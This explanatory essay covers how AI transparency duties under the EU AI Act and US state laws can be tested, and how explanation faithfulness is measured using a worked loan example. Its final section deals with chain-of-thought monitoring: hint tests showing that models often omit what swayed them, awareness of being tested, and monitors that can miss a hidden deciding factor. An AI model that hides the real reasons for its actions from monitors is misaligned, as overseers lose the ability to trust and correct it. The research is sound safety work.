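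In its guide to *Article 15*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS turns part of the requirement into yes-or-no checks. These include whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded tests under difficult conditions. Two inspectors could easily agree on the answers. But a provider could pass both checks by carefully documenting a very inaccurate system, because neither check covers whether the accuracy is appropriate.

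### Notices and marks

The duties in Article 50 took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Generative systems must mark their output in machine-readable form. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

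A label is about the easiest thing in the Act to test for, but some of the wording still needs interpretation. Whether it is "obvious" that someone is talking to a machine depends on who that person is. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act with the documents that interpret it, shows that the Commission's guidelines consider different audiences for chatbots and deepfakes. A chatbot needs no notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant member of its audience would know it was AI. For deepfakes, publishers must also consider children, the elderly and people with little experience of digital media.

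The marks in AI-generated content must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible. The Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, explain each of these four terms in one sentence. A voluntary code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to attach digitally signed metadata to most content and also hide a watermark in it. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text under 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) needs no mark.

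The code also divides reliability into measurable parts. Engineers test how accurately a tool detects the mark in unaltered content, then how much that accuracy varies with the content's length, size and subject. For robustness, they test whether the tool still works under changed conditions. This operationalises the duty, in the sense described earlier, and makes it much easier to examine. But Orrick's comparison lists no minimum detection rate in the Act, the guidelines or the code. Engineers could agree that a tool finds 80% of the watermarks in cropped pictures and still have no rule for deciding whether that is enough.

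### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* is the part of the AI Act most likely to help the nurse. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III has legal or similarly serious effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank would have to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 itself doesn't define "meaningful" in this way.

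Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. The exemption for older systems, read literally, covers the whole Act apart from the banned practices, so a bank with an old scoring model might owe the nurse no explanation under Article 86 even after 2027. A court would probably have to settle both points.

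She may also have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these words in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. The agency gave her some information about its assessment, but this suggested her credit was good.

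The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If an agency claims that the information would reveal trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a blanket exclusion for trade secrets.

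This gives "meaningful" some testable content. If the nurse's bank tells her that she would have got the loan without the two missed phone bills, someone with access to the model could check by removing the bills from her file and rerunning the model. The word "actually" also matters, because an easy-to-follow explanation of some other procedure wouldn't satisfy the Court. The judgment leaves open how many such changes the bank has to mention, and which ones.

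An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only certain high-risk systems. Article 86 does apply only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. But the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, so Article 86 could still matter where an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score. Many banks make decisions this way, so the overlap is probably smaller than it seems.

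### Checking that disclosures are true

Most of these duties produce documents, and outsiders often can't check whether a document is true, as with IBM's chip hours in the transparency index. Three American states have passed laws that address this problem in different ways. The laws apply to the largest developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about whether the company follows its own framework. It also protects employees who report dangers. Such an employee may well know that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, which an outsider could not learn from reading the framework.

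New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the trade news site The Paypers, reports that the law covers developers with annual revenue of over $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. It is easy to check whether a developer met the deadline once people know when it learned of the incident, but the deadline does not help uncover incidents that the developer never reports.

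The Illinois law, SB 315, goes furthest. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. An auditor who can see a company's records and question its staff can check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework and reported the results accurately. It is harder to judge whether the company promised enough. Under SB 53, for example, developers describe in their own frameworks the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, so a company with a weak framework could follow it and truthfully report that it had complied.

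The EU has chosen inspection by a regulator. Under the 2026 amendment, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. It can appoint independent experts and auditors to help, and fine companies for giving it false or incomplete information. It must publish its decisions on violations. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own or its group's general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority would normally oversee a bank's scoring model.

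### What a test can settle

For each duty, the table lists what an inspector could establish and what would still need interpretation. The dates for Articles 12 to 15 apply to the uses listed in Annex III.

| Duty | Applies from | An inspector can check whether… | Someone has to interpret… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs (Article 12) | December 2027 | the system records events automatically | which events are "relevant" |
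| Instructions (Article 13) | December 2027 | the listed information is there | "sufficiently transparent" |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | December 2027 | someone can stop the system | how well overseers must understand it |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | December 2027 | the provider has declared a figure | "appropriate" |
| Notices and marks (Article 50) | August 2026 | the label or mark is present | "obvious", "robust", "reliable" |
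| Explanations (Article 86) | August 2026 | the deployer has answered | "clear and meaningful" |
| Safety frameworks (American state laws) | January 2026 or 2027 | the developer has published one | "materially misleading" |

The division isn't permanent. "Reliable" could mean almost anything until the code of practice described what to measure, and a minimum detection rate would make it a pass-or-fail test. Someone could create a similar test for "sufficiently transparent", for example by giving loan officers 50 cases and requiring them to recognise at least 40 of the scores they shouldn't rely on. The test would be objective, although setting the threshold at 40 would still be a matter of judgement.

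Companies may also aim only to satisfy the checklist, as they can aim only to raise a transparency score, because inspectors can confirm that a document exists much faster than they can find out whether anyone understands it.

### Who fills in the words?

For high-risk systems, the EU has left much of this work to standards bodies. The Commission asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed "harmonised" standards. A system that conforms to these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, so the standards are very influential even though they are voluntary. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on how providers should manage quality. The others, including those that might explain what "appropriate"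 accuracy means, were still in development.

Standards bodies are a sensible choice for setting the format of a log or the method for testing a watermark, because engineers know most about these. They are a weaker choice for deciding how many creditworthy borrowers a bank may wrongly refuse, because a committee of engineers has no special authority on that question and the nurse is unlikely to be a member. The committee could avoid the problem by standardising how providers measure and report accuracy and letting them choose the level, but then an "appropriate" level would be whatever each provider could defend.

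Regulators specify what other terms in the law require through guidelines and codes. The Commission has assessed the code on marking AI content as adequate, so companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it creates no presumption that a company has obeyed the law. Companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. Lawmakers sometimes specify what a term requires themselves, using another law. Under the 2026 amendment, certain products that meet the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products automatically satisfy Article 15's requirement of "appropriate" cybersecurity. There is no equivalent for accuracy, because there is no existing law to use.

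Courts make the final decision on what all of these terms mean, but only when a case reaches them. This matters most for Article 86, because the harmonised standards cover the duties of providers, not the explanations that deployers owe to the people they make decisions about. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case waited almost three years for the Court of Justice to answer the Austrian court's questions, and the Austrian court still had to apply the answers to the refusal of her €10 phone contract.

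## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a credit agency has to explain the procedure it actually applied, but a lender can break that rule without knowing it. Nobody at the nurse's bank can find the reasons for a refusal by inspecting a model with millions of weights, so the bank has to run a separate program that produces a post-hoc explanation, which an employee puts into a letter. The letter may be clear and still misdescribe the model. Researchers have proposed hundreds of tests for explanations, many of them for faithfulness to the model, but two faithfulness tests can give opposite results for the same letter.

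### Attributions and rationales

An explanation of a single decision is often a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output. A selected rationale names the features that mattered, or highlights the words that mattered in a text, without numbers. A bank can turn an attribution into a rationale by naming only the two or three features with the highest numbers.

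Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant a refusal score between 0 and 1, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.60. For simplicity, the model uses only three facts: missed payments, loan size and income. A tester can remove a fact by replacing it with the figure for a typical approved applicant and running the model again.

| The nurse's own facts in the file | Refusal score |
|---|---|
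| All three | 0.90 |
| Loan size and income | 0.80 |
| Missed payments and loan size | 0.60 |
| Missed payments and income | 0.55 |
| Missed payments only | 0.50 |
| Loan size only | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.20 |
| None (the typical approved applicant) | 0.10 |

Loan size matters mainly in combination with income. In an otherwise typical file, her loan size alone raises the score by 0.20 and her income alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.70. A model could easily learn such a pattern, because a loan that is large for a nurse may be small for a surgeon.

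Occlusion is the simplest way to get an attribution from these scores. It removes one fact at a time and records how far the score falls. Shapley values, which come from game theory, take more computation. The program starts from the typical file, adds the nurse's facts one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each fact adds. Her missed payments add 0.40 in the two orders where they come first, 0.30 when only loan size comes before them, 0.35 when only income does, and 0.10 in the two orders where they come last. The average over all six orders is 0.275.

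| Method | Missed payments | Loan size | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.225 |

Occlusion ranks missed payments last by a wide margin, while Shapley values rank them just behind loan size. Both rows are calculated correctly from the same eight scores.

Real models have far more features. Even thirty features give over a billion combinations, so programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations. Other methods avoid the combinations. Gradient methods measure how steeply the score changes when a feature changes very slightly. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's scores for them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. For language models, some researchers use attention, the weights with which the model combines information from different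 words. For images, the result is usually a heat map.

### A convincing explanation can be wrong

Asking a loan officer or a doctor whether an explanation makes sense tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is true to the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measured the two separately for models that process text, using seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. For a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the words with the highest attention weights were more plausible than the words LIME picked out, but less faithful to the model. They matched people's markings better (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match), but removing them lowered the model's confidence by only 0.13 on average, compared with 0.19 for LIME's words and 0.06 for words chosen at random.

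An odd-looking explanation is also hard to interpret. If a heat map for a chest X-ray highlights a corner of the picture, the model may be relying on a hospital's label there, or the heat map may be wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a viewer can't tell which, and that a sensible-looking heat map can hide a flawed model. Their review covers 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without human participants. The most common way, in 119 of them, was to compare explanations with a known right answer, often one that people had marked. Auditors most need faithful explanations of models that decide for bad reasons, but such explanations score badly on this comparison.

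Engineers can sometimes guarantee faithfulness by design. In some of the systems that DeYoung and colleagues tested, one model selects a passage and a second model makes the decision from that passage alone, so the passage must contain everything the second model used. This design doesn't show why the first model selected the passage, and it doesn't help a bank that has already bought a different kind of model.

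### Three measures and one loan

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and observe what the model does. Let s(x) be the model's score for the full input x, and R a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures:

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is a slightly confusing name, because lower values are better. If the rationale contains most of what the model needed, the model's score should hardly fall when it sees only the rationale. Higher values are better for comprehensiveness, because the model's score should fall a long way when the rationale is removed.

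Suppose the bank may give the nurse only one reason, and is choosing between missed payments and loan size.

| Reason in the letter | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Loan size | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |

Missed payments rank higher on sufficiency, but loan size ranks higher on comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because loan size has most of its effect in combination with income. Her loan size does little without her income, so it looks weak on its own. But removing it also removes the effect of the combination, so the score falls by much more than it does when the missed payments are removed.

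Infidelity is a measure for attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the numbers in an attribution as predictions of how the score will change, and average the squared errors:

Infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a change to the input, and E is the average over the changes the tester chooses. In the loan example, where each fact is either present or removed, φ·I is the sum of the attributions for the removed facts. A lower score means the explanation is more faithful to the model.

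If the tester removes one fact at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of exactly zero, because it measures how the score changes with each of those removals. The Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.013. If the tester removes two facts at a time, occlusion does much worse. For example, it predicts that removing loan size and income will lower the score by 0.65, but the score falls by only 0.40. Over the three possible pairs, occlusion has an infidelity of 0.055 and the Shapley values have 0.014. So the ranking under a single measure can also reverse, depending on which changes the tester tries. Yeh and colleagues showed that gradient and occlusion explanations each have the lowest possible infidelity for one particular choice of changes, and linked Shapley values to another.

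Yeh and colleagues also measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability alone does not make an explanation true to the model, because the most stable explanation is one that never changes, such as a letter that gives every applicant the same reasons.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals don't require a very strange model. They construct a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and give three attributions for the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first.

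### How far the measures disagree in practice

A proof that measures can disagree does not show how often they do. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods on four models that process documents such as forms and receipts, and scored the explanations with 17 metrics across eight datasets. They then calculated how closely the metrics' rankings of the methods correlated, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

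The metrics agreed more than the loan example might suggest. Sufficiency correlated strongly with four other faithfulness metrics, including two that measure how fast the model's confidence falls as features are removed in order of importance. The Sensitivity-N metric correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. The Infidelity and Monotonicity metrics did not correlate with any of them.

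Those two zero correlations seem to come from flaws in the metrics themselves. Monotonicity gives a method 1 if the model's score changes steadily in one direction as features change, and 0 otherwise, and a little noise was enough to produce a 0 most of the time. Infidelity, in the version that Saifullah and colleagues used, gave nearly the same score to almost every method. With so little variation in their scores, neither metric could have correlated with the others. The strong correlations also call for some caution, because those metrics all replaced features with the same substitute values and could share any error that the substitutes caused.

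Agreement on how methods rank on average also doesn't settle which explanation of a single decision to believe. Raw attention and a gradient method called integrated gradients were both among the four most faithful methods on average. Saifullah and colleagues used them to find out what one model relied on to sort scanned documents. According to raw attention, up to 80% of the most important features came from the image of the page, while according to integrated gradients, they came mainly from the text. A developer who wanted to know whether the model used the documents' text or only their layout would get opposite answers from the two methods.

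Older results were worse. In 2020, Richard Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular metrics correlated only weakly with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes their work and adds that the method one metric ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. The paper recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues came to a similar view on explanations of a model's uncertainty.

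Even when metrics agree, it is rarely clear what score is good enough. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the methods in the 362 publications they reviewed into 41 groups, 21 of which at least partly concern faithfulness, and found that few metrics come with a threshold. They suggest comparing an explanation with a random one. In the loan example, a reason picked at random would have an average comprehensiveness of 0.25, so loan size, at 0.35, does better than chance. But doing better than chance is a low standard for a letter that someone may base her next application on.

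### Faults that engineers can reduce

Some disagreement comes from the way testers remove features. A photograph with black squares, or a sentence with every third word missing, may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may fall sharply because the input is strange, whether or not the missing part was important.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the way of removing parts of an image can matter. They tested several kinds of heat map for a model that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches of each scan in order of supposed importance and averaged the model's remaining confidence, so lower scores were better. When they blacked the patches out with a value darker than anything in the real scans, the six versions they compared scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the heat maps looked worthless because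 a random order scored 0.355. When they instead made the model ignore the patches in its internal calculations, the best two methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512.

The order of the best two methods also changed with the type of removal, though the gaps between them were within the margin of error. The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate models. But the contrast with random removal is large, and an auditor who had tried only black patches would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

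An earlier remedy, a procedure called ROAR, was to retrain the model. Sara Hooker and colleagues deleted the supposedly important features from the data and trained a new model on what was left. Because the new model was trained on data with these gaps, a fall in accuracy had to come from the lost information. By this test, several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. However, ROAR tests a new model, which may have learned to rely on different features from the model that refused the nurse.

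*ROAD*, a later test, fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes another problem that ROAD's inventors found. The shape of the deleted region can give away the answer, since a model can still infer from a bird-shaped hole that there was a bird.

A good substitute therefore has to erase the information and still leave a natural input, and these aims conflict. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proposes checking whether the information is erased by giving the model a picture made entirely of the substitute, for which every possible answer should get about the same score. It also describes a model that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. If a program fills in the deleted background realistically, it will put the snow back, the model will still answer "wolf", and the test will suggest that the snow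 didn't matter.

Saifullah and colleagues chose their substitutes by deleting features at random and keeping whichever substitute reduced the model's performance least, reasoning that any extra harm probably comes from the altered input being unusual. This is reasonable, but a substitute that fails to erase the information would also do little harm, so the method needs a check like the one in *Back to the Baseline*.

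The same problem is harder to see in loan files. If a program changes each fact independently, it may create a 22-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job, and the model's score for that person means very little. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tests for this by taking two features with a correlation of 0.95, generating altered inputs with and without that correlation, and calculating how probable each altered input is.

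Another check is quick and requires no deletion. Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled models' weights and looked at whether the heat maps changed. Some common methods produced much the same heat maps even after the model had lost everything it learned, so those maps can't have been describing what the model learned.

Better substitutes and checks like these should remove much of the disagreement, but they can't remove all of it. In the loan example, every score is exact and no input is strange, yet the two measures still give different letters the better score.

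### What is the letter claiming?

Shanklin and colleagues think this remaining disagreement comes from the requirement itself. They rewrite eight common measures in a single mathematical form and find that the measures differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree mostly because the requirement behind them is incompletely specified. Everyone accepts that an explanation should match the model's behaviour, but this doesn't fix what the explanation says about that behaviour. They distinguish this from arguments about fairness, in which people often have rival ideas of what fairness is, and from a disagreement between two thermometers, at least one of which is inaccurate.

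"Main reason: missed payments" in the nurse's letter might mean that the missed payments were enough on their own to produce a high score, which sufficiency tests, or that the score would have been much lower without them, which comprehensiveness tests. An attribution is just as ambiguous, since the bank could intend its numbers as predictions of how the score will change or only as a ranking. Nobody can check whether a statement is accurate without knowing what it means. In the terms that Wallach and colleagues use for measurement in general, the systematised concept is missing.

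The argument is persuasive for the loan, but its weak point is that Shanklin and colleagues admit only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. They leave out ROAR, which retrains the model, and any measure based on the model's internal steps, so it is not very surprising that the remaining measures share one idea of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must trace the calculation inside the model has a rival idea of faithfulness, and that dispute looks more like the one about fairness. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation and measure they examined.

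A lender might also abuse the idea by picking whichever measure makes its letters look best and calling that its "specification". Shanklin and colleagues answer that the choice needs reasons, which others can examine. Some measures also fail under any specification, which limits the lender's choice. Monotonicity, for example, gave nearly every method a 0 because of noise, not because it reflects a different view of what faithfulness requires.

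A simpler remedy would be to make lenders write the claim out in full. "With a typical loan size, you would have been accepted" has only one reading, and it is true, since the score in the table falls to 0.55. "The missed payments alone would have put you halfway to the maximum score" is also true. Full sentences would remove the ambiguity, but the bank would still have to choose which true sentence to send.

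Shanklin and colleagues say three kinds of reason can justify that decision. Explanatory reasons concern the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain. Institutional reasons come from the rules on what the explanation must disclose. Normative reasons come from the purposes the disclosure serves. The researchers test these categories on the letters American lenders have to send.

### American refusal notices

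In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons". The duty goes back to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the federal Regulation B sets out the details. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement of faithfulness.

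The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible, said in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but the duty remains. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted the notices to show applicants where they fell short and help them spot errors in their files.

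Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose which reasons to give for a machine-learning model's decisions, and the bank applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as "credit history". It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a measure of faithfulness related to one that did well in DocXEval. The procedure therefore has a standard of faithfulness built in, and one can ask what justifies that standard.

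The reference profile should lie close to the line between approval and refusal, as Shanklin and colleagues conclude. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who wants to improve also needs to know what separates her from people who only just passed. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a reference, but their own illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Comparison with that applicant could direct someone to a weakness that many successful applicants share.

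How an explanation should treat combined effects is harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, where the model's probability p of default becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit checks by 2.5, each independently.

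| Factor | Share under the Wells Fargo procedure | Fall in score if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons would name late payments and credit checks. But correcting either factor in the combination would help the applicant more than correcting either factor the notice names. If the lender had recorded her use of credit wrongly, the notice would not prompt her to check it.

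Splitting the combined effect has some merit, because counting 4 twice would exaggerate what the two factors did. The regulation doesn't require or rule out splitting, since lenders need not say how a factor counted against someone or use any particular method to choose the reasons. The educational purpose favours ranking factors by what would happen if each changed alone. But that ranking fails if a model adds a penalty when either of two facts is bad, and both are. Correcting one fact leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either fact, even though the two plainly caused it.

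Shanklin and colleagues leave this open, but say that a lender that uses the Shapley ranking needs to justify letting fair shares decide what it tells applicants. They also leave how to score and combine the model's responses to later work.

The nurse's European bank could apply similar reasoning. The Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is closer to comprehensiveness than to sufficiency. With the cut-off at 0.60, the bank would have accepted her if her loan had been a typical size, but with a clean payment record she would still have scored 0.80 and been refused. A letter that gave missed payments as the only reason would do well on sufficiency, but it would lead her to spend a year improving her payment record when she needed to change the loan size.

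The bank could also avoid splitting the combination by treating loan size and income as one factor, "loan too large for your income". The Wells Fargo procedure, applied directly to the refusal scores, would then give that factor a share of 0.55, against 0.25 for missed payments. The factor would also do better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this reason covers two facts and the other covers only one. If the letter could name any two of the three facts, loan size and income would do best on sufficiency, while missed payments and loan size would do best on comprehensiveness. Someone at the bank also has to decide before the program runs which facts belong together, and that grouping can determine which reason the nurse reads.

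## Can the reasoning of a language model be made visible and measured?

The bank's loan model turns three facts into one score, so a few numbers can explain much of its behaviour. Suppose the bank replaces it with an agent, a language model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. The agent reads forty pages of the nurse's bank statements and payslips, orders a credit report, writes several thousand words of reasoning and recommends refusing the loan. A feature attribution could still give every word in the file a number for its effect on the word "refuse". But if the agent mistook a fortnightly payslip for a monthly one at the twelfth step and used the wrong income from then on, the attribution would show only that the payslip mattered.

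The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, could show the mistake itself. A loan officer can check a line such as "Income: €1,400 a month" against the file. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see such text as a new opportunity for AI safety, because people can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warn that this opportunity may be fragile.

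Outside evaluators don't always have access to a model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research measured how often Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Apollo couldn't give a matching figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with an older model, GPT-5.5.

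### Planting a hint

It's hard to test whether written reasoning is faithful, because nobody has an independent record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers get round this by planting a cause. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it:

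Faithfulness = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models trained to reason at length. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) repeats the exercise on models whose weights anyone can download and reports much higher figures, though they depend on the judge. The overall rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint was 69.7% when judged by a Claude Sonnet model and 82.6% when judged by a mixture of text search and locally run models. The two judges differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that push a model towards agreeing with someone's stated opinion. A model might write "the professor says B, but let me check" and then choose B, and judges can reasonably differ over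 whether that acknowledges the hint.

The models ranked in a similar order under both judges, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages. The rise from 39% to 70% or more isn't evidence of progress, because the questions, hints and judges all changed along with the models.

### Informative is easier to measure than faithful

A hint test covers only one influence on a model's answer, the hint that the tester planted. Most influences aren't planted, and a model that mentions every hint could still misdescribe them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the model's written reasoning.

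Written reasoning can often be useful to an observer even when it isn't fully faithful. Suppose the agent writes that it will refuse the nurse because her loan is too large, when her postcode was the deciding factor. A monitor (usually a second language model that reads the first one's work) could still predict the refusal from this unfaithful reasoning. It might also detect a plan to skip the credit report, but it would not detect the postcode's influence.

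Monitorability is how well an observer can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, so it depends on which facts the observer wants. It's easier to measure than faithfulness because many of those facts are recorded. For example, if records show whether an agent skipped a credit report, a tester can check whether a monitor reading the agent's reasoning gave the right answer.

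### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose two easily computed proxies for monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step the person would need to reach the same answer. A language model grades both from 0 to 4. Gibberish gets 0 for legibility, and so does text in a different language from the question. For coverage, reasoning with none of the necessary steps gets 0, and a complete proof might get 4.

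They grade only hard tasks, since a model may not need the reasoning on an easy one, and the text could be an afterthought. They also grade only correct answers, because scores that included failures would reflect a model's ability as well as its openness. They don't deduct marks for wrong turns as long as the necessary steps are there.

Emmons and colleagues tested the grader on good reasoning that they had damaged by putting some of it into code, replacing words with nonsense, and deleting paragraphs or the most important step. The scores fell as they should have, with legibility dropping to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions.

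| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Because the scores are so close to the maximum, the measures can detect a collapse but can't do much to separate good models from one another. Emmons and colleagues treat most of the differences as negligible. A high score also doesn't show that a model used the steps it wrote. The grader can confirm only that the written steps are enough to reach the answer, and Emmons and colleagues say they aren't measuring faithfulness or testing models that try to deceive.

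Legibility alone can be misleading. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on programming tasks and graded its reasoning with the same method. It scored a perfect 4 for legibility but 0.81 for coverage. The text was easy to follow but left out most of the reasoning behind the program.

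### How much does the reasoning add?

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that needs no grader. They call the prompt X, the reasoning Z and the output O, and ask how much Z tells an observer about O beyond what X already did. Information theory has a standard quantity for this, the conditional mutual information:

I(O; Z | X)

To estimate it, they run the same prompt 16 times. For each output, they compare its probability given its own reasoning with its average probability given the reasoning from all 16 runs:

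Score = ln p(output | own reasoning) − ln (average of p(output | reasoning) over all runs)

Suppose there are four runs instead of 16, and the agent's first run ends in "refuse". The probability of "refuse" is 0.8 given that run's reasoning, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four runs had contained the same boilerplate reasoning, the four probabilities would be equal and the score would be zero.

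The score sets a limit on what any monitor can gain. Let Y be the fact the observer cares about, such as whether the refusal letter will state the nurse's income correctly, and let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

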